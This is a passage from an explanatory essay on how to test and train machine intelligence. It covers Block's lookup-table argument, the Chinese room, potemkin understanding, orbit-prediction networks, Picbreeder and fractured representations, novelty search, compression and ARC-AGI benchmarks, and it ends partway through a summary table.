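Twenty years before Atkins wrote, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that really is just a search engine. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He left human judges out of the definition because they are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the chatbot he had written.

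Block's argument has five steps:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
2. A large, clever team with unlimited time could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer everything as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
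3. A very simple machine could use the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.
4. This machine could respond sensibly to anything the interrogator might type.
5. The machine is not intelligent.

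If all five are true, being able to give sensible replies is not enough to make a system intelligent. Whether it is intelligent must also depend on how it produces them.

Most readers accept the fifth step at once. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of it for exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time by copying each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but anyone who learns the method stops admiring him for it.

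Block's argument excludes only one way of producing answers. It doesn't imply that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. If they built a machine that learns and solves problems, its answers would be its own, just as a grown child's are despite the parents' work. Block also doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain. He thinks Martians who behaved as we do could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

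### Too big to build

Nobody could build this machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, there would be 10¹⁶ possible opening remarks, and the team would need a reply to each of them and then to everything the interrogator might say next. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour-long conversation contains about a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

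Block accepts this but says his argument needs the machine only to be logically possible. If someone defined a square as a shape with four equal sides, a rhombus would refute the definition even if nobody had ever drawn one. In the same way, a claim about what intelligence is has to hold for imaginary machines as well as real ones.

Block also suggests ways to make the machine smaller. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and store the shared beginnings of conversations only once. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. But 850 words still allow about 10²⁹ strings of ten words, and Block admits that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

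He is right about definitions. Size matters a great deal, though, if we want to know what we can infer from a real machine's good score. Since the table for open conversation can't exist, any real machine that keeps giving sensible replies to new remarks must be doing something else. A fixed test doesn't rule out a table, because the answers to a million yes/no items fit in 125 kB. A network could therefore be a mere search engine for the Mindpixel items it trained on, but not for an unlimited supply of new ones. That leaves Atkins's harder case, a network that gets new questions right by some method that still falls short of understanding.

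Someone could try to repair the definition by requiring sensible replies without an explosive search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had described avoiding that explosion as the task of intelligence. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because the added condition is about what happens inside the machine. He also expects every such repair to meet a new counterexample. For this one, he imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the motion of every particle in your body. It needs no gigantic table, but he thinks it isn't intelligent. This example is much less convincing than the table. A simulation that detailed would reproduce every step of your reasoning, so the computer may well be reasoning too.

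### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program, whatever kind it is, can't be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching and combining the symbols, and passes back answers that convince native speakers. He is running a program for answering questions in Chinese, yet he understands none of them.

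The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this assumes its conclusion, because the memorised program might understand things that the man does not.

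Other critics propose connecting the program to cameras and limbs, so that its words are linked to the things they describe. This is close to French's view that human answers depend on having a body. Searle replied that signals from a camera would just be more symbols for the man to shuffle. Others point out that we also judge other people's understanding by their behaviour, and McKinstry made the same point about consciousness.

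The story relies heavily on our intuition about one man with a book. A language model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion operations for each word or piece of a word. A man doing one operation a second would take more than 4,000 years to produce the first one. Our intuitions about what such a process would understand are hard to trust.

Even if Searle is right, his argument counts no more against McKinstry's test than against any other, because no score on any test would show that a program understood. Atkins's objection is more useful to an experimenter, because if understanding affects what a system can do, a researcher can look for the effect. A person who understands what a haiku is will judge a poem the same way however the question is worded, and can write a haiku as well as define one. Someone who understands why planets stay in orbit can also say what would happen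 if the sun were twice as heavy, because she has a correct model of what causes the motion.

### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam reveals so much about a person because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will define a haiku wrongly and also write one wrongly, so a single question can expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a small set of questions a *keystone* if only people who understand the concept can answer all of them correctly.

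A keystone designed for people can test a machine's understanding only if the machine misunderstands concepts in similar ways. A model that answers the keystone correctly without understanding the concept has what the paper calls *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the word, GPT-4o recognised that it didn't rhyme.

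Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model defined a concept, then judged whether given examples fitted it, wrote examples of its own, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, models got 40% of both the writing and editing tasks wrong. For judging examples, the paper gives a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing, which means the models got a little over a quarter of those judgements wrong.

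In another test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. On the same scale, the average disagreement score was 0.22, which means the classification conflicted with the model's original answer about 11% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A person with a wrong but stable idea of a haiku would classify her own examples consistently.

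The study shows that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept. It is less clear how much better people would have done. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the tasks were not too hard for people, but they cite examples of strange failures rather than human scores. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one that scans. Developers have since replaced the seven models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates do not describe the models of late 2026.

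### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. His law also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses could not handle. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

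They simulated ten million sequences of planets circling a sun and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R²* (a measure of fit, where 1 is an exact match) above 0.9999. They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough.

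The network learned the forces badly when it received 1% of the true values for our solar system. The researchers next trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its output. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and all five were nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the researchers ran it on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

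Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to output the whole board, they often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded the networks for legal moves, and they had learned as much about the board as they needed to choose them.

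In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with gravity to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain coordinates instead. They also added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions a network could use.

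To see what a network had learned, researchers searched for weighted sums of its internal activity that matched a given physical quantity. When the network could use 100 past positions, these sums gave the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R²* of about 0.998), but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When it could use just two, they gave the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse only roughly.

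A network given only a planet's last two positions has too little data to fit an ellipse. It can still approximate the next position by starting from the present one, repeating the planet's last step and correcting for gravity. It needs that correction to predict well, so it learns to calculate the force.

A network can therefore learn the right law from training on prediction alone, which counts against the idea that such training produces only surface patterns. But the networks with longer memories predicted more accurately, because they fitted an ellipse to many points, which is less sensitive to noise. A trainer who selected by score alone, as McKinstry planned to, would have kept those networks and discarded the one that had found Newton's forces. The networks that fitted ellipses had also learned something true about orbits, but their predictions would probably be wrong if a second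 star passed by.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that they could read the state of the board from the internal activity of a network that plays Othello. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network's choice of moves changed to match. This is stronger evidence than reading the activity alone, because it shows that the network was using the information. However, Vafa and colleagues cite work that found a collection of separate rules of thumb inside such a network. The findings are compatible, since a network could work out most of the board by rules of thumb and then use the result.

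Each of these networks learned one narrow subject from scratch. The results go out of date more slowly than scores for commercial models, but they are weak evidence of how much physics a large language model understands.

### Right almost every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested current models for consistency with 544 easy prompts. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and a model passes a family only if it gets all four right on repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

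The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Given several attempts, they could solve every family of questions. But when they had to be right every time, they passed only 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The weakest of the 18 models had an 80-point gap between the share of families it could solve given several attempts and the share it solved every time.

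Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and eight in a row 78% of the time. The exam requires more than four right answers per family, so a pass rate of 86% suggests that the best models' errors were concentrated in a few families. These models seem to have had trouble with particular tasks, in addition to making occasional slips.

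Those tasks mostly involved looking at pictures. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less on these tasks than on text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap between people and models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models have since replaced those six, but the result fits the same pattern of visual errors. A model that miscounts mugs may still understand what a mug is and what counting means, so this is weak evidence for Atkins, whose argument was about a network that answered questions in text.

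The exam also makes models look less reliable on easy questions than they are. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts. A random sample of easy questions would contain far fewer that models get wrong.

### How consistent people are

People fail easy questions too. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday questions, many of them trick questions. The benchmark's makers used to say on its website that this was better than any model they had tested, but they have since crossed out the claim.

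Groups of people also differ from each other. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people in psychology experiments. When researchers repeated the experiments with new participants, the results matched the originals with an average *R²* of 0.84, so a model could hardly be expected to reach 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that has since been replaced, reached 0.62. It was clearly less human-like than the new participants, but their gap from a perfect match was still about two-fifths as large as the model's.

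People are also inconsistent, which weakens any argument that a single slip proves a lack of understanding. This does not fully answer Mancoridis and colleagues, because their point is about the kind of mistake. When people err because they are tired, misread a question or hold a wrong idea, others can usually guess what else they will get wrong. A user who sees a machine explain a rhyme scheme perfectly has no such warning that it will then fail to rhyme.

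### Adding the checks to the test

McKinstry could have built some of these checks into Mindpixel. He could have put "Are most cats bald?" next to "Are most cats furry?", and "Does 'cat' rhyme with 'hat'?" next to a definition of rhyme, then given credit only when a program got a whole group right. A program that guesses at random passes a group of four one time in 16, and a single item one time in two. The yes/no format would still have left out writing and editing, where many of the failures in the potemkin study occurred.

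Scoring by groups works better for testing than for training. A program that improves from two right answers in a group to three would get no credit, but selection depends on rewarding small improvements. A trainer would do better to score items individually during training and use groups only in held-out tests.

A lookup table could still answer extra items if they are fixed in advance. Storing answers to four versions of each of a million items would take 500 kB instead of 125 kB. To rule out a table, people can reword the items after training has finished, since no table could hold every possible rewording.

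A system that generalises well in most places and fails oddly in others is harder to rule out. Mancoridis and colleagues made their keystones stricter by requiring a model to define a concept and also judge several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples. A few checks are enough for people because people's misunderstandings are few and familiar, but nobody has a comparable list of machines' misunderstandings. Models trained to pass these checks may also learn to do so without improving elsewhere.

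Researchers could also look inside the system. Liu and colleagues could do this because they knew which force to look for, but nobody has an equation for common sense. A network can give correct outputs from a fractured internal representation, which is one reason to consider other training targets.

Block would see each new check as another repair that invites another counterexample. That is a serious problem for a definition of intelligence, but less so for a test. A doctor's tests are useful even though they can't exclude every conceivable illness, and each new check leaves fewer ways for a machine to score well without understanding. Such checks can therefore answer much of Atkins's objection, though never with certainty. They can't answer Searle's objection, because he would reject any evidence from behaviour, and they bring Bradbury's question about consciousness no closer to an answer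 than it was in 2001.

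## Would a different target do better than a test of knowledge?

McKinstry had compared his test to a copy of the Mona Lisa, used to judge attempts at evolving the painting. Yudkowsky agreed that this could produce another copy, but told McKinstry that "you can't use it to evolve Leonardo da Vinci". Yudkowsky cared about the ability that lets minds produce answers, not the answers themselves. A machine could reproduce the answers without having that ability, just as a forger who can reproduce one painting perfectly may be unable to paint anything else.

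In the same message he criticised Cyc on similar grounds. He wrote that the important question about a store of common sense was whether it duplicated "the relevant functional complexity" of the common sense in one human mind. McKinstry replied to much of the message two days later but did not mention Leonardo.

### Copying a painting

In December 2008 the programmer Roger Alsing tried McKinstry's example on the real Mona Lisa. His program, which he described in Asynkron Systems' *Genetic Programming* (2008), stored a picture as a list of 50 semi-transparent polygons. It copied the list, changed the copy slightly, drew the result and compared it with the painting. If the new picture was closer, the copy replaced the old list. After 904,314 rounds, according to Boing Boing's *Genetic Programming* (2008), the polygons formed a convincing Mona Lisa. Alsing explained in a follow-up for Asynkron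 Systems that the population was only two, a parent and a child.

McKinstry was therefore right that comparison with a picture is enough to evolve a copy. But the finished list of polygons contains nothing about faces in general and would be little help in painting another face. Alsing's task was also well suited to selection because moving one polygon leaves the other 49 where they are, so the program could correct the picture a patch at a time.

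Evolution has more trouble when small changes affect the whole picture. Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and bred the next 15 from the ones they liked. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the brightness or colour of each point from its coordinates. Breeding changed the network's weights and sometimes added neurons and connections. The site had no set goal, but its users found pictures of butterflies, cars and a skull.

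In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) turned six of these pictures into targets. They used Picbreeder's software, but replaced the human visitors with a score for resemblance to the target. They made 20 attempts at each picture, each with up to 30,000 generations and 150 candidates per generation instead of 15.

| Target | Successes in 20 runs | Average generations if successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in new network | Connections in original |
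|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

Only 26 of the 120 runs succeeded. Each failed attempt at the skull went through 4.5 million candidates, whereas the original line of descent took 74 generations of 15 candidates each. Even the successful runs produced bloated networks, because the score rewarded any change that made part of the picture more like the target.

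Woolley and Stanley blame setting a target at all. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People kept them because they were attractive, but a program looking for a skull would have thrown them away, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would have penalised them more heavily.

The comparison is unfair to the scored search in one respect, because the search had to find a particular skull that Picbreeder's users had found without being asked to look for one. Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve that skull again on purpose. They answer that Picbreeder's real achievement was a steady supply of good pictures. That is close to what Yudkowsky wanted, but people chose the pictures by taste, so the result doesn't show how a machine could do it.

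The failure also does not apply to every kind of training. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues point out in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) that gradient descent reproduces Picbreeder's pictures well if the network's layout is fixed in advance.

### Two ways to draw a skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture. They rearranged Picbreeder's skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it calculated. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to match the colour of every pixel. The two skulls looked identical, so nobody could have told the networks apart by comparing pixels, however many they sampled.

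The two networks were very different inside. Each neuron responds to every point in the picture, so the researchers could draw its responses as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Some neurons corresponded to the overall shape and others to the eyes or mouth. Changing a single weight could open the jaw or make the skull wink. The trained network was a patchwork that became symmetric only at the final layer, and changing any of its weights just distorted the skull.

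Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job, such as drawing the left and right sides, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They compare it to badly written software in which someone has pasted the same calculation into many files, so correcting one copy leaves the others wrong.

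This illustrates Yudkowsky's distinction. Both networks can produce the picture, but only the first could easily be adapted to draw a different skull. A trainer who scores only the answers has no reason to prefer the first network. McKinstry had told the Extropians that GAC was a black box and that its internals should not matter to anyone who valued the Turing test.

Large language models may have the same problem, but this is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed at the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. We can't tell from these answers whether it learned one general method of adding or just had enough examples to cover each case separately.

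The paper argues for a position but does not settle the question, and its main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Training on a single picture of a skull also did nothing to push the network to represent the mouth as a separate part. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two skulls, or eight, or trillions. With enough skulls, it might become easier for a network to learn once that skulls are symmetric than to learn each skull separately.

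Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better even on one picture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and developed clearer, more symmetric parts. To measure the organisation, they changed each weight slightly and had an AI model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Some weights in their pruned networks passed this test, but none did in networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods. But the approach worked only near a particular number of layers, which varied by picture.

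Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training target. They trained a second network to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from a compressed summary. The first network had to answer correctly and keep its activity easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. This made the first network's internals visibly tidier on pictures.

They also tried it on division in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97. Networks often memorise the training examples of such problems quickly but take far longer to solve held-out ones. The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. With the extra term, the median network reached 99% accuracy on the held-out problems in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with that penalty alone. Computation would fall by less, since the second network needs training too.

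Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this paper and the earlier one about the skull. The earlier paper hinted that a good internal organisation might require a search without a fixed goal. The new one suggests that gradient descent may produce such an organisation if the target also covers how a network reaches its answers.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley had already tried removing the goal altogether. In *novelty search*, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested, a candidate scores well if its behaviour differs from what earlier candidates did. *NOVELEAT*, a paper that combines the method with ordinary scoring, gives the usual formula:

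*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*)

Here *x* is the candidate's behaviour, *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are the *k* most similar behaviours on record, and dist is the distance between two behaviours. The novelty *ρ* is the average distance from *x* to those *k* behaviours.

Suppose robots are being evolved to reach the exit of a maze, and only a wall separates one dead end from the exit. If robots are scored on how close they get to the exit, the whole population ends up in the dead end, because every way out leads further from the exit at first. If they are scored on novelty, the tenth robot to stop there scores almost nothing. A robot that stops somewhere new survives, and eventually one of its descendants finds the exit. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when they rewarded closeness.

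*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues from such results that the more ambitious a goal is, the less it helps to score candidates by their closeness to it, because the early steps look nothing like the end. If that is true of human-like intelligence, any fitness test, including McKinstry's, would be a poor guide to it.

Novelty search also has difficulty with ambitious goals, because there are too many ways to be new. The robot's behaviour is defined only by where it stops, so the population soon runs out of new dead ends. On a test of a million yes/no items, however, two random answer sheets differ on about 500,000 items, give or take 500. Nearly every random sheet is therefore as novel as any other, so the novelty score can't guide the search. A researcher could compare something simpler than whole sheets, but would first have to know which differences matter.

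*Quality-diversity* methods are a compromise. They keep the best candidate of each kind, so a good crescent does not have to compete with a good butterfly. Earle and colleagues note that this helps evolution reach Picbreeder's pictures. Someone must still decide what the kinds are and what makes a candidate good.

Earle and colleagues also tested whether AI could take over the human part. They rebuilt Picbreeder and had models that can interpret images choose which pictures to breed, with no set goal. The models found recognisable objects, but the human collection was more varied and its images were sharper. The models reached a car through related objects (a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament), whereas people had reached one by way of a face, an eye and a frog. Giving the models many different personalities made their collection more varied but also produced many nondescript, noisy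 images. In this experiment, at least, it was hard to replace the human judgement that had made free exploration work.

### Predicting the next word

People had already produced an enormous collection of examples without being asked, in ordinary text. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued that compressing text was a good test of artificial intelligence. Imagine a machine that knew how likely people are to write any given string of words. Asked a question *Q*, it could choose each answer *A* with probability

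P(*QA*) / P(*Q*)

where P(*Q*) is the probability of a conversation that begins with *Q*, and P(*QA*) is the probability of one that begins with *Q* followed by *A*. The machine would then answer as often in each way as people do, and a judge could not tell it from a person.

Compression is one way to score such a machine. Standard coding methods store a text in about log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the probability the machine gave it. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. If the machine gives "furry" a probability of 1/8 after the words "Most cats are", storing that word takes three bits, compared with one bit at a probability of 1/2.

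Marcus Hutter, a researcher in the theory of AI, started a prize for this kind of compression in 2006. Entrants now have to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia text. By 2024 the record was about 111 megabytes, or 0.89 bits per character. The program that restores the text counts towards the total, so hiding the text inside the program gains nothing. The same rule would deal with the lookup table that threatened McKinstry's test, because including a 125 kB table of answers would make the program 125 kB longer.

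Entrants may use only one processor core and limited memory, which rules out large language models. The size rule would also exclude them, because a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte it would be compressing. But Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, which take up roughly 60,000 gigabytes. The 70-billion-weight version is small compared with that much text, so it cannot have stored every answer separately.

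Language models start out with the same target as Mahoney's machine. Pretraining raises the probability the model gives to each next word, which is the same as reducing the number of bits needed to store the text. Each word becomes a test item in which the preceding words are the question, the writer's word is the accepted answer, and the probability the model gave that word is the score. By this count, Llama 3.1 trained on about ten million times as many items as Mindpixel collected.

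McKinstry was right to expect that a neural network could learn from a very large collection of graded human answers and apply what it learned to new questions, though the collection would have to be as large as Minsky said.

Ordinary text differs from Mindpixel's collection mainly in what it contains. Nobody checks it the way Mindpixel's contributors checked their items, and it includes lies, jokes and mistakes, but it also includes arguments, instructions, computer programs and replies to other people. "Most cats are furry" depends on one fact, while predicting the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel, an example Ilya Sutskever has given, may require following the whole plot. McKinstry's collection of validated statements could not include items like that.

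This partly answers Yudkowsky. Text is still only what minds have produced, but a model that has to predict trillions of different passages can't do so well by copying any one of them. It does better if it learns how people come to write what they write. In the same way, a network trained on a hundred million paintings would learn something much closer to "good pictures in general" than to the Mona Lisa.

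There is also now evidence that a system first trained to imitate human text can help produce work that no person had done before. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Learning to predict text was only part of the reason, since a mathematician was involved and developers also train such models by reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

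But next-word prediction is a crude measure of intelligence. A million words of English take about five million bits to store. Learning a fact that comes up only once in them might save five bits, a millionth of the total. Getting slightly better at common phrases could save far more. A model can therefore improve its score without getting much better at knowledge or reasoning, and it can also improve by memorising repeated passages.

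A target based purely on compression also does not reward a description for being easy to adapt unless the data already contain the variations. Kumar and colleagues argue that the shortest description of a single picture of a skull need not have separate controls for the jaw and the eyes, since neither moves in the picture.

### Reward in every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring the ability to succeed at anything, instead of any particular kind of output. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

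Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
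- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

The term 2^−K(μ) gives simple environments more weight. The reward from an environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe is multiplied by 1/1,024, and the reward from one that takes 20 bits is multiplied by about a millionth. An agent that plays chess very well but does badly at everything else gets a low score, as does one that knows everything about cats but can't work out the rules of a new game.

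Nobody can calculate this score. There are infinitely many environments, and no program can compute K for every one of them. To see why, suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. With a few more lines, it could go through all environments in order, stop at the first one with K above 20,000, and simulate it. The extended program would be much shorter than 20,000 bits, yet it would simulate an environment that requires a program of more than 20,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

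In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the formula by sampling random short programs as environments. They used these to rank several simple agents, with sensible results. But the weight each environment gets depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment and counts for a lot. Most short random programs are also dull, and few involve anything like a conversation or a physical object. The formula is valuable as a definition of what a general target would cover, but it gives a trainer little help in choosing environments.

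### Learning something new

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the French AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued against measuring skill itself, because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. Roughly, his measure divides the skill a system gains across a range of tasks by the knowledge it started with plus the experience it needed, with more credit for tasks that differ from its experience.

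Suppose two programs reach the same level at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after fifty million. They would do equally well in a tournament. On Chollet's view, the first is far more intelligent, if nobody built chess knowledge into it. By the same standard, a perfect score on Mindpixel after a hundred passes through its items would be very weak evidence of intelligence.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, but all of them rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowledge of subjects like history doesn't help.

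In 2025 two very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from Sapient Intelligence, had 27 million weights and scored about 40%. The Tiny Recursive Model, from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, had only 7 million and scored about 45%. Both were trained only on puzzles of this kind and altered copies of them. GPT-4.5, which had passed the Turing test in San Diego, scored about 10%, though on a different selection of puzzles.

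In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched the small networks with a model of fairly standard design, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card. The model learned from the training puzzles and from the example pairs in the test puzzles, but not from their answers. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set.

These networks had almost no knowledge, so their results show that the test measures something else. They also show that it does not measure general intelligence, since a network that can only do coloured-grid puzzles got nearly half of them right. Vakde notes that every concept needed in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, which helps in studying how efficiently a network learns but makes the test narrower than Chollet's definition.

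Case and Danger also had some success without a neural network. Their program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for short rules that reproduce the example pairs. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, at a cost of 0.0035 cents each. The program used compression as the target for learning one rule from a few examples, which is a much smaller task than modelling all of Wikipedia.

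By December 2026, ARC-AGI-2 was close to solved. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With software that also preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

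Newer models have pushed both figures up.

| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result with the standard software, at 81.2%.

The results show that current models can pick up an unfamiliar game quickly, and more efficiently than people do by the test's measure, which counts only actions taken during a game. Chollet's definition also counts everything that came before, and these models had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The results therefore don't show that the models needed less experience than people to acquire this ability.

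### Whether learning can be gamed

Goodhart's law still applies when the target changes from skill to learning, because a developer can still train a model on the test task, here by generating thousands of similar games. The model then starts with habits that suit the test, such as trying each button once, but is scored as though it had learned everything during the test.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. These settings seem reasonable, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. But the model itself didn't change, so the benchmark can only be used to choose between models if they are tested with the same software.

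Contest entries depend on many such choices. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. It used an openly available language model, with no training on the test games. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the permitted hardware and rewrote parts of the software to save memory. These last two changes have more to do with the contest's limits than with how well a system learns.

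ARC Prize's main defence is to replace the test. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses for known ones. Such tasks come close to requiring the inventiveness of Leonardo da Vinci, and they will be hard to mark because an answer key can list only ideas that someone has already had.

### Cost, gaming and results

| Target | Cost of scoring one candidate | How the score can mislead | Main results |
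|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no test of knowledge | Very low | Leaks, lookup tables, clues in the wording | McKinstry's full plan untested |
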